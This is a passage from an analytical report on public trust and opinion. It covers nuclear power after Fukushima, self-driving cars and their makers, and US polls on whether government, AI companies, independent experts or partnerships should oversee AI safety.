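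In Japan, confidence fell from a much lower starting point. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared nationally representative surveys from January 2007 and July 2011. The share of Japanese people who thought current rules and regulations were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% to 9%, and the share who would support new nuclear stations if they were safer fell from 41% to 30%. Several earlier nuclear accidents in Japan, including one at a uranium plant that killed two workers, may explain why confidence was so low in 2007.

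Independent investigators concluded that the Fukushima accident was preventable and that the operator, the regulators and the government had failed to meet basic safety requirements. The public's loss of confidence was therefore partly justified, though it came before these findings.

British opinion of nuclear power hardly worsened. The share of people who were fairly or very concerned about it fell from 54% in 2010 to 47% in August 2011, and the share who wanted more nuclear stations rose from 17% to 23%. The 2011 survey was online and the earlier one face to face, and more people chose "don't know" online, so opinion may not have improved, but there is no sign of a collapse.

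Poortinga and colleagues suggest that British people may have thought the causes of the accident were unlikely to occur in their own country. They cite research after Chernobyl, which found that people's attitudes to nuclear power were closely related to whether they blamed the particular reactor and how it was run, or nuclear technology in general. Similarly, people who blame OpenAI for the Hugging Face hack might think no worse of other AI developers, though polls can't yet show whether the hack changed ratings of any developer, including OpenAI.

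Differences in opinion between countries are also hard to explain by objective circumstances. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* examined opinion in at least 23 countries from 1996 to 2016. A model that treated the accident as a simple cause of opinion change explained little beyond the influence of each country's reliance on nuclear energy.

### Accepting plants and wanting strict rules

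Most of these studies measured only whether people accept nuclear power. The Japanese question about current rules comes closest to measuring demand for oversight. After Fukushima, only 9% thought the rules were sufficient, roughly half the earlier share, while conditional support for safer stations had fallen by about a quarter. The other 91% did not necessarily all want stricter licensing, because some may have been undecided and others may have thought that no rules could make nuclear power safe enough.

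*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports that Chinese views of nuclear risk had partly recovered after Fukushima. Acceptance had also recovered a lot among people for whom it had fallen sharply, but tolerance of nuclear incidents had decreased substantially. An industry can evidently regain some support and still face a public that expects a better safety record than before.

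The Yucca Mountain study is harder to classify because its measure of opposition combined rejection of the site with support for the state law against nuclear waste disposal, an extreme form of legal control. It can't show whether Nevadans who trusted the department more would have wanted fewer inspections at a site they accepted. Flynn and colleagues did suggest that the government might have to set safety standards that satisfy the public, even if these went well beyond what experts considered necessary.

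Regulation may be part of what makes nuclear power acceptable to Americans, as it seemed to be for data centres in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, 87% of 1,016 US adults agreed with renewing the licences of plants that "continue to meet federal safety standards". Bisconti also tested safety messages as reasons to support nuclear power, and one of the most effective was about monitoring by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.

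The licence question doesn't show how strict people want the standards to be, because it assumes plants will meet them. People who think the current rules are excessive could agree with it, and so could people who want much tougher ones. Pollsters could ask whether licensing should become stricter, become looser or stay the same, then compare the answers of people who trust the operators with the answers of people who don't.

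### Why has American support risen?

Nuclear power is now popular in the United States. In Bisconti's May 2026 survey, 77% favoured using it to generate electricity, matching the highest level since the series began in 1983. Bisconti's report also advises on how to increase support, but Gallup's polls show a rise as well. In March 2025, 61% were in favour, up six points from 2023 and one point below Gallup's 2010 record. In March 2026, Gallup found that 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure so far.

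People are warier of nuclear power when the plant would be near their homes. Gallup (2026) found that 45% favoured building a plant in their area and 53% opposed it, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001. When Bisconti asked about adding a small reactor next to the nearest existing plant, 70% found it acceptable. Bisconti's question refers to a specific site, which for many respondents is probably not very close to home.

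Bisconti's respondents mostly gave benefits such as clean air, low cost and reliable electricity as their reasons for supporting nuclear power. Opponents mostly mentioned danger. If growing trust in operators had caused the rise in support, more supporters would probably have mentioned safety or good management. Worry about energy also seems important, since 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

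This doesn't prove that people now see more benefit in nuclear power. Bisconti reports that the share of people who think it will be important for meeting the country's electricity needs has stayed fairly steady while support has risen and fallen. People may instead care more about benefits they already recognised, because energy has become a bigger concern.

Confidence in operators could have risen too. In the same survey, 58% had a favourable impression of the nearest nuclear plants and how they had operated recently, and 22% had an unfavourable one. Bisconti describes this as part of a positive trend but gives no earlier figure for the general public, so the size of any change is unclear. Respondents also rated safety experts at a nearby plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the best sources of accurate information about nuclear energy. Bisconti notes that they may have been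 responding to the expertise these names suggest rather than to anything they knew about the organisations.

An exercise in Bisconti's 2025 survey shows how difficult it can be to separate perceived benefit from perceived competence. Respondents saw a graph comparing how much electricity different energy sources produced with the maximum they could produce. American nuclear plants have averaged at least 90% of their maximum every year since 2004. The share of respondents who strongly favoured nuclear power rose from 29% before they saw the graph to 44% afterwards. In 2026, eight written messages about benefits and safety raised it only from 30% to 33%. Neither survey had a comparison group, so some people may have changed their answer just because the pollster asked twice. The graph is also evidence of both benefit and competence, because a plant that runs at nearly full power all year is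 a reliable source of electricity and suggests that the people running it are good at their jobs.

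## What do self-driving cars show about trust in makers and machines?

Self-driving cars are AI products that people can watch at work, and researchers have asked people about the makers separately from the cars. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, Hurst and Sintov (2022) varied skill and honesty in the same experiment, an approach missing from the research on carbon capture. A message about the car's skill affected people's acceptance of the cars more than a message about the maker's skill, which made little difference.

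### Skilled makers and skilled cars

In spring 2020, 938 American participants each read one of eight messages, which described either a self-driving car or its maker as having high or low competence and high or low integrity. The messages described a highly competent maker as skilled, knowledgeable and technically sound, and a maker with high integrity as open and concerned with passengers' safety and the public interest.

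Participants then rated their support for things like the sale and wider use of self-driving cars in the United States, on a scale from 1 to 6. Hurst and Sintov call this "policy support", but it is a form of acceptance. They also measured willingness to ride in the cars. The table shows how much each description changed these two outcomes and the rating it was meant to change.

| Description | Rating when low | Rating when high | Rise in support | Rise in willingness to ride |
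| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker's competence | 4.21 | 5.61 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Car's competence | 4.40 | 5.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Maker's integrity | 3.52 | 5.22 | 0.25 (maker and car combined) | 0.42 (combined) |
| Car's integrity | 3.93 | 5.08 | 0.25 (combined) | 0.42 (combined) |

The messages about makers changed ratings of the maker's competence by 1.40 points, more than the 0.90 points for the car. But support rose by only 0.12 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.295).

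A maker's skill may still matter. The published statistics imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.10 points to a rise of about 0.34, so the true effect could be as large as that of integrity. Participants who read that the maker was unskilled still rated its competence just above the midpoint of 4, so the experiment compared a very capable maker with one that seemed average, not incompetent.

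Integrity raised support from 3.77 to 4.02, and its effect did not differ significantly between makers and cars. The published tests imply a rise of about 0.32 for one and 0.18 for the other. Neither is reliably larger than the 0.12 rise for the maker's competence, so this experiment does not show that a maker's honesty matters more than its skill.

All these effects are small. The eight messages together explained 3% of the variation in support, and even the 0.45-point rise is about a third of a standard deviation. The participants came from the recruitment website Prolific, half of them were 30 or younger, and 63% were at least slightly liberal, so older or more conservative Americans might have reacted differently. Hurst and Sintov also don't report whether describing the maker as skilled made the maker seem more honest.

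The experiment's biggest limitation is that it measured only acceptance, so it can't show whether any of the messages changed how strictly people wanted the cars regulated.

### Does skill worry people who doubt the motives?

Hurst and Sintov found no sign that describing a company as skilled lowers support among people who have just read that it is dishonest. Support should fall in that case if skill makes a badly motivated company seem more dangerous. Averaged across makers and cars, competence raised support by about 0.29 points, and the test of whether this effect depended on integrity was far from significant (p = 0.614). The published statistics imply that competence raised support at both levels of integrity, by about 0.24 points at one and 0.33 at the other.

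That is evidence against the idea, but not strong evidence about companies, because most of the rise came from the messages about cars. Only about 117 people read each message, which is too few to show whether people worry more about a skilled, dishonest maker than about an unskilled, dishonest one, unless the difference is large.

The low-integrity maker in the experiment also didn't care about passengers' safety. Skill is less likely to increase the danger from that kind of misconduct than from deliberate harm.

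Before collecting the data, Hurst and Sintov predicted that competence would matter only when integrity was low. Their results didn't support this, as they acknowledge when they report the tests. But in their summary they write that the car's competence matters "primarily when integrity associated with the technology is low". They also conclude that competence can make up for low integrity in a car but not in a maker.

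These statements require the combined effect of competence and integrity to differ between cars and makers. The experiment found no significant difference in that effect for support (p = 0.206) or willingness to ride (p = 0.084). The second result is close enough to significance to make the idea worth testing again with more people, but the summary goes beyond what the experiment found.

### Riding in a car and flying in an aeroplane

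Before the experiment, Hurst and Sintov surveyed 1,691 people about self-driving cars and another 853 about aeroplanes. The table shows how much more willing people were to travel, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each extra point they gave the vehicle or its maker. Each figure is adjusted for the other three ratings and for demographics, politics, experience and knowledge.

| Rating | Willingness to ride in a self-driving car | Willingness to fly |
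| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle's competence | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Vehicle's integrity | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Maker's competence | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Maker's integrity | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

Only competence predicted willingness to fly. Hurst and Sintov suggest that a self-driving car's integrity matters because the car has no pilot or driver, so passengers are trusting the machine itself to do the right thing. They add that people are more likely to attribute intentions to unfamiliar machines.

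The two surveys differ only in their figures for vehicles, though. The figures for makers are almost the same in both, with a modest link for competence and none for integrity. It's unclear what people meant by a car's integrity. Siegrist has pointed out that a washing machine can break down but can't deceive anyone. A respondent who trusts a self-driving car "to do the right thing" may just expect it to brake for a child, which is a belief about its competence.

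The survey and the experiment gave nearly identical estimates of how willingness to ride changes with the maker's perceived competence, though only the survey's was statistically significant. In the survey, each additional point of perceived competence predicted a 0.17-point increase in willingness to ride. The experiment's messages raised competence ratings by 1.40 points, so the survey would predict an increase of 1.40 × 0.17 = 0.24 points, and the experiment found 0.22. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the survey held opinions of the car constant. Still, the most natural reading is that a maker's skill has a small effect, which the experiment had too few participants to distinguish from zero.

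An earlier survey by Hurst and Sintov also suggests that trust adds little by itself. Among 455 people, perceived risks, perceived benefits and general feelings about the cars accounted for 63% of the variation in support, on top of demographics and familiarity. Trust in the cars then accounted for only 3% more. As with GM food, people who liked the technology tended to answer every question favourably.

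### Makers, regulators and the technology

Other researchers have asked about trust in the people responsible for the cars, but mostly to explain acceptance. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *Public Acceptance of Fully Automated Driving*, tested a model that combines social trust (trust in the people and organisations behind a technology) with perceived risks and benefits. They measured acceptance as general attitude, willingness to pay and intention to use the cars, none of which covers support for regulation. Hurst and Sintov cite this work as evidence that trust in good intentions is associated with acceptance.

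Hurst and Sintov also describe a 2021 study by Waung and colleagues, which separately measured trust in makers, in regulators and in the cars' technical capabilities. People who saw a higher risk of failure were less willing to ride, and trust in the cars' capabilities helped to explain the link. Here trust was a consequence of perceived risk, the reverse of Siegrist's model. Like the experiment, the study suggests that potential passengers care more directly about whether the car works than about who made it.

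In *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, a study of pedestrians and cyclists, people who credited makers with more "operational competence" felt safer around self-driving cars. This seems to show a larger role for makers, but the study measured competence by whether people wanted makers to share data about trips, performance and safety concerns. Wanting a company to disclose its safety data is closer to demand for oversight than to belief in its skill, so the finding may be that people who wanted more disclosure felt safer.

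Recent polls rarely ask whether the makers of self-driving cars are competent, although some touch on their motives. In London, 29% of people support driverless taxis and 42% oppose them, and the London Datastore reports that 17% would trust the companies to collect and analyse personal data. Mass Transit quotes Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, who thinks that progressive opposition in San Francisco may come from a general mistrust of corporations. That is plausible, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the robotaxi firm Waymo, and Amazon owns its rival Zoox. But it is one consultant's guess, and he also suggests that the reason could be a dislike of AI.

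### Has experience with robotaxis raised confidence?

Driverless taxis are now common in several American cities. InsideEVs reports that Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week. If people judge makers by performance, this record should gradually make them more confident.

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew survey in which 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Part of this gap must exist because nervous people tend not to book a robotaxi. Even if riding caused the whole 35-point gap, it would raise the share of all Americans who are comfortable by less than two points, because so few have tried it.

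Living near robotaxis may also increase trust in them. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, about 30% of parents in areas that Waymo serves would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% of parents in other cities. But Waymo may have started in places where people were already keen on new technology. Even in Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's main markets, most people still doubt that the cars are safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

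Americans have become more doubtful about the safety of driverless cars, a discouraging trend for the makers. Mary Page James of Gallup reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that the share of Americans who think roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% in 2018 to 58% in October 2025. This happened even though the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31% over the same period.

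Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) also found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined. Comfort with driverless trains and subways increased, so people had not become more suspicious of all automation.

Knowing more about self-driving technology doesn't seem to be enough to raise people's confidence in it. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* describes an index by the research company J.D. Power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58%, but confidence stayed at 39 out of 100.

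Trust shows signs of recent improvement. The table compares YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) and *Driverless Cars* (2026), which each polled more than 1,100 American adults.

| Share of US adults who | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are enthusiastic about driverless cars | 25% | 32% |
| Are worried about their use | 75% | 69% |
| Expect widespread use to cause more deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
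| Oppose driverless taxis in their city or town | 58% | 51% |
| Think a driverless car is safer than an average person's driving | 7% | 7% |

Most of these changes are slightly larger than the difference of about five points needed to be statistically significant. But in an undated earlier poll by YouGov, 35% were enthusiastic and 70% worried, almost the same as in May 2026, so opinion may have dipped and recovered rather than improved steadily. The share who think the cars are safer than human drivers didn't change.

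### After a crash

Bad news can change opinion faster than good performance does. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, reports that the motoring organisation AAA found 63% of American drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle in late 2017. The figure rose to 73% in 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal.

The timing makes the crashes a likely cause, but the poll had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about them. The effect doesn't seem to have been permanent. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that about six in ten drivers in AAA's 2025 survey were afraid of self-driving vehicles, which is close to the level before the crashes, although it took years of further development to return to that level. Only 13% would trust a ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier.

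These polls measured fear of riding, so they can't show whether people blamed a particular company's engineers, its managers or the technology as a whole. Technical failure is one of the main worries. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 59% named malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis and 53% named difficulty with unexpected situations, both of which are doubts about the cars' competence.

But 59% also named job losses for human drivers, which a more skilled maker wouldn't prevent and might make worse. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a survey of 2,081 people in which 42% said they would refuse to use robotaxis even if the cars were completely safe. The exact figure deserves caution because the report is second-hand and the question was hypothetical, but it suggests that proof of safety wouldn't win over everyone.

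### Do people who would ride still want rules?

YouGov's May 2026 poll is unusually useful because it asked about regulation of driverless cars separately from acceptance of them. It found that 71% of adults wanted more regulation, 11% wanted no change and 6% wanted less.

In the same poll, 36% had ridden in a driverless car or would like to. YouGov doesn't publish this group's views on regulation, but the poll's totals limit what they could be, as in the Quinnipiac poll. At most one in six of the group (6 of the 36 percentage points) can favour less regulation. At least about one in five (7 of the 36) must want more, and the true share is probably much higher.

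Comparing different groups of people gives a mixed picture of whether comfort reduces demand for oversight.

| Group | Would feel safe as a passenger | Want more regulation | Want less regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–29 | 40% | 53% | 16% |
| Aged 30–44 | 38% | 60% | 4% |
| Aged 45–64 | 24% | 79% | 4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 14% | 87% | 2% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 23% | 65% | 10% |
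| Family income of $100,000 or more | 38% | 74% | 5% |
| Northeast | 19% | 77% | 5% |
| West | 40% | 69% | 6% |

Younger people feel safer in driverless cars and are much less likely to want more regulation, as one would expect if feeling safe reduced demand for regulation. But richer people also feel safer, and they are, if anything, more likely to want regulation. People in the West are twice as likely to feel safe as people in the Northeast, yet their views on regulation differ by only eight points. Each group has only a few hundred respondents, so chance could explain the differences by income and region, though not the large one by age. Age groups also differ in many other ways, and young people may care less about road rules.

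Specific rules are popular as well. In an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, 68% said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 85% supported making these cars pass special safety tests. That support must have included more than half of the people who didn't say they would feel unsafe. In the same poll, 79% wanted a human backup driver, a rule that would remove much of the reason for having robotaxis.

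FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports similar results from three Texas cities. In Austin, 36% considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. In each city, 80% to 83% wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies. At least four in ten of the Austin residents who thought the vehicles safe must have supported mandatory reporting. A campaign group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, ran the poll, so its wording may have favoured stricter rules.

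It is less clear what people mean by "more regulation". In the May 2026 poll, 40% weren't sure whether driverless taxis operated in their state, so many probably didn't know what rules already applied. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes very different proposals. A bill in Washington, D.C., would limit the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling. A bill in New Jersey would require at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only service.

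Someone who admires Waymo's engineers could support the tax because she worries about traffic, and the New Jersey bill because she thinks Waymo's cars would meet its requirements. People can also judge one company much more harshly than the industry. *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025) reports a survey in which about half of Americans thought Tesla's "full self-driving" technology should be illegal. The survey doesn't show whether they doubted the software, the company's honesty or both.

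## Whom do people want in charge when they doubt both companies and government?

In February 2026, 67% of Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that they had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that began the same week, 65% thought the government had done too little. If both figures are right, at least 32% of Americans hold both views.

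People who doubt both companies and government may be comparing the government with the alternatives. The pharmacist might rate the government's handling of AI 3 out of 10 and still prefer it to companies, which she rates 2. On this theory, relative trust drives demand for oversight, and surveys that make people choose between institutions can test it.

### Doubting the government and wanting it to act

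Democrats have less confidence in the government than Republicans do, but are more likely to want it to do more. The last row of the table shows the smallest overlap the 2026 figures allow.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Think government has done too little, early 2026 | 77% | 53% |
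| Minimum share holding both views in 2026 | 51% | 14% |

Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, and Democrats' and Republicans' confidence moved in opposite directions. Much of the doubt therefore seems to be about who is running the government. A Democrat can distrust the current administration and still want a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model, because the regulator should outlast the president.

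People could also doubt the government because they want it to do more about AI. Someone who thinks it has neglected AI has good reason to lack confidence in it, and can reasonably still want it to act.

Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey from YouGov, which questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. In that survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. So at least 51% of respondents, or about seven in ten of those who wanted government involved, wanted this without reporting that they trusted it to make those decisions.

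Even fewer people, 15%, reported trust in AI companies. Government's five-point lead seems too small to explain why 71% want it involved, but this measure can't show which of two institutions a person distrusts more. The pharmacist, with her scores of 3 and 2, would probably not report trust in either.

About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, and were much less likely to want AI slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted government involved, slightly more than the national figure. Greater trust in companies evidently doesn't always come with less demand for regulation. But these respondents also trusted government more, which could have offset any effect of trusting the companies.

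### Which governments do people trust?

People in many other countries have more faith in their regulators. The table combines results from a 2025 survey of 25 countries, reported in Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* and *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Medians are the middle values across the countries.

| Trusted to regulate AI effectively? | Median: yes | Median: no | Americans: yes | Americans: no |
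| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

Americans trusted the European Union about as much as their own country. They seemed less doubtful about their government than in February 2026. The questions, answer scales and dates all differed, so it's hard to know how much opinion changed.

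The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Yet Indians had the lowest average support for AI regulation in the seven-country survey, the opposite of what we would expect if trust in the regulator made people want regulation. Greeks might reasonably prefer an outside regulator, since around four in ten trusted the European Union, nearly twice as many as trusted Greece.

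As with GM food, trust seems to reflect general feelings. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the European Union trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of people with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with feelings about AI. Among Greeks, 62% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted the European Union to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Worry about AI could therefore be part of why people both want more rules and doubt that anyone will enforce them well.

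### Government or Anthropic?

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults to choose between Anthropic and the US government, which were then in a public dispute about the safety of a new model. The question was, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?"

- 30% chose "I trust the U.S. government".
- 14% chose "I trust the AI company, Anthropic".
- 56% chose "I'm not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion".

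The 44% of respondents who had an opinion trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, which Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presents as the view of the whole public. Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted it more than Anthropic, even though the administration was Republican.

Only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but answers to a more general question in the same survey suggest that a better-known company would not have done better. Asked who should usually have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% of respondents chose the government and 15% chose the companies, while 35% were unsure. Many more people had an opinion when they didn't need to know about a particular dispute, and nearly all of the increase went to the government.

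Giving someone the final say is different from trusting their judgement, though. The pharmacist might expect the government to make mistakes about AI but think an elected government has a right to decide which risks the public takes. She would then choose the government even if she thought Anthropic was more likely to be correct.

### Does the wording create the majority?

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and a required government review of advanced models to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its questions deserve a close look.

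The first of these questions included the companies' best argument, that they "understand the technology best". But in the company-led option, the companies would also judge whether they were meeting their own standards. Someone who wanted engineers to write the rules and outsiders to check compliance had no suitable answer. In the question about review, the government would do the testing under both options, so the choice was only about whether companies could refuse.

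Earlier questions may also have led more respondents to favor the government. If respondents answered in the published order, they had already considered five questions about government testing or review, two of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national security testing, in a question that included the criticism that testing could give government too much influence over companies. It was highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. So wording can shift support by nearly 20 points, but a majority supported oversight in every version.

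Other pollsters' results also suggest that the preference for government isn't just a product of the institute's polling. The institute's respondents chose government-led standards over company-led ones by 2.6 to 1, and Verasight's preferred government to companies by more than 3 to 1 when asked who should have the final say. The institute's 62% for government is higher than Verasight's 49% mainly because fewer of the institute's respondents were unsure.

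In another survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 1,202 adults read arguments for and against each proposal before giving their views. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments. After reading them, 79% favoured requiring AI systems to pass a government-run test before anyone uses them for decisions with a big effect on people's lives, such as in healthcare or banking. The proposal covers a different kind of AI from the most advanced models, but the result makes it less likely that support for government testing depends on hearing only one side.

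### When independent experts are on the list

The options a poll offers affect people's answers more than the wording of the question does. People prefer government to companies by a wide margin when those are the only two choices, but they prefer independent experts to government when a pollster includes them. In a Gallup poll that let people choose more than one option, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to.

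| Question | Government | AI companies | Independent experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should lead on safety standards? (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 24% | Not offered |
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight) | 49% | 15% | Not offered |
| Who should test AI before release? (Gallup) | 48% | 37% | 72% |
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (Anthropic) | 20% (federal) | 15% | 43% |

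The questions differ too much to compare percentages between rows, but the order is the same each time. Fathom's *AI Governance* also reports that Americans trust independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure AI has guardrails, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. Fathom is a nonprofit that wants to design AI governance, so it has an interest in this result, but the other surveys support it.

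The phrase "independent experts" is attractive because it suggests both good faith and competence, but it's vague. Respondents may not have considered who would choose or pay the experts, or whether companies would have to let them examine their models. Support could fall if a pollster described a real organisation with a budget and a director.

### Partnerships

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025, that included shared control as an option. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% of respondents gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, including 48% who gave a 10.

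Respondents then read that AI systems were becoming more capable and answered "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". More than half of those who picked a type of organisation chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

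The most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, which is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option. But respondents could also have distrusted every organisation on the list, or wanted independent experts, who weren't on it.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how people's choices varied with the importance they gave to monitoring. The table shows their published coefficients converted into percentages for a woman born between 1965 and 1979, with a household income of $50,000 to $99,999, who rates both the importance of American leadership in AI and her concern about Chinese leadership at 8 out of 10.

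| Estimated chance that she chooses | If she rates monitoring 5 out of 10 | If she rates monitoring 10 out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multinational partnership | 22% | 43% |
| Public-private partnership | 24% | 18% |
| US government | 12% | 14% |
| Private firms | 13% | 5% |
| None of the above | 29% | 19% |

People who care more about monitoring are much more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. They are no more likely to choose a public-private partnership, the option that most clearly gives developers a role. The percentages would differ for other people, but the model assumes that caring about monitoring is related to these choices in the same way for everyone.

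The question was also about who should run AI systems, not who should regulate them. The pharmacist could want private firms to run AI under strict government rules, just as private firms make medicines, and her answer would count as support for private firms.

Other polls give reason to doubt that Americans want international control. In Anthropic's survey, only 20% trusted international bodies to make decisions about AI. Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Fathom reports that support for international coordination on highly advanced AI drops sharply when the question makes clear that the United States would give up some control. Many of RAND's respondents may have pictured a partnership led by the United States.

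### Do people think regulators understand AI?

None of these surveys directly tested whether people who prefer government do so because they think its officials understand AI well enough, or despite thinking they don't. Verasight's came closest. Its answer giving companies the final say included the reason "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and only 15% chose it.

More than 15% may think companies understand AI better. The pharmacist could agree completely with that reason and still want the government to decide, so she would have to choose the government's answer. The AI Policy Institute's question has the same problem, although it attributed the claim that companies understand AI better to some officials and industry leaders. The two results show that reminding people of companies' expertise isn't enough to make most of them want companies in charge, but not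 whether people reject the claim or think it doesn't matter.

Pew's questions about regulating "effectively" are no clearer, because a regulator could fail through ignorance, lack of staff or pressure from lobbyists. Fathom reports that Americans see the obstacles to progress on safeguards as largely political rather than technical. This is only indirect evidence that people doubt the government's willingness to act more than its ability to understand AI. The 2023 American survey covered governments' power to regulate AI, which officials could have without understanding how a model works.

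A better survey would ask people whether they agree that "government regulators know enough about AI to judge whether a new model is safe", and ask the same about company engineers and independent experts. If people who think regulators know too little want government control as much as everyone else does, their support probably doesn't depend on regulators' competence, and they may just want someone other than the company to decide.

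### Expertise under someone else's control

These results might be consistent if people want to use developers' expertise but don't want developers to make the final decisions. Drug regulation already works in a similar way. A drug company runs most of the trials of its own medicine, and a regulator decides whether anyone can sell it.

Several results support this reading. The percentages in Gallup's question about testing total 157%, so at least 28% of respondents must have wanted more than one kind of tester. Some of the 37% who wanted each company to test its own systems must also have wanted independent experts involved, because 72% of respondents chose the experts. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% supported putting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a permanent legal footing, and 17% opposed it. The question explained that the office had agreements with several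 major companies to test their most advanced models. In the same poll, 69% supported protecting AI company employees who report safety risks to the government, after reading an argument that these employees are often the only people who know about the problems.

The RAND result is weaker evidence than it seems. Public-private partnerships were popular, but not especially so among people who cared most about monitoring. Some respondents may have chosen a partnership as a compromise between two institutions they distrusted, without thinking about what either would contribute.

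People may also want expertise from outside the companies. The popularity of independent experts fits this reading at least as well, as does the finding that 43% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves. To tell the two readings apart, a pollster could offer a choice between company engineers working under a regulator's orders and outside scientists who know less about the model. Respondents should choose the engineers if they mainly value expertise and the scientists if they mainly value independence.

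Most Americans seem willing to let experts check AI systems and let government do the enforcing, whichever experts they prefer. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before release, and 81% supported letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". At least 70% must have supported both. These questions had no "not sure" option, which probably raised the figures, and the second didn't specify who would decide that a system was risky. Some people might withdraw their support if a government official decided, and others if an engineer at the company did.
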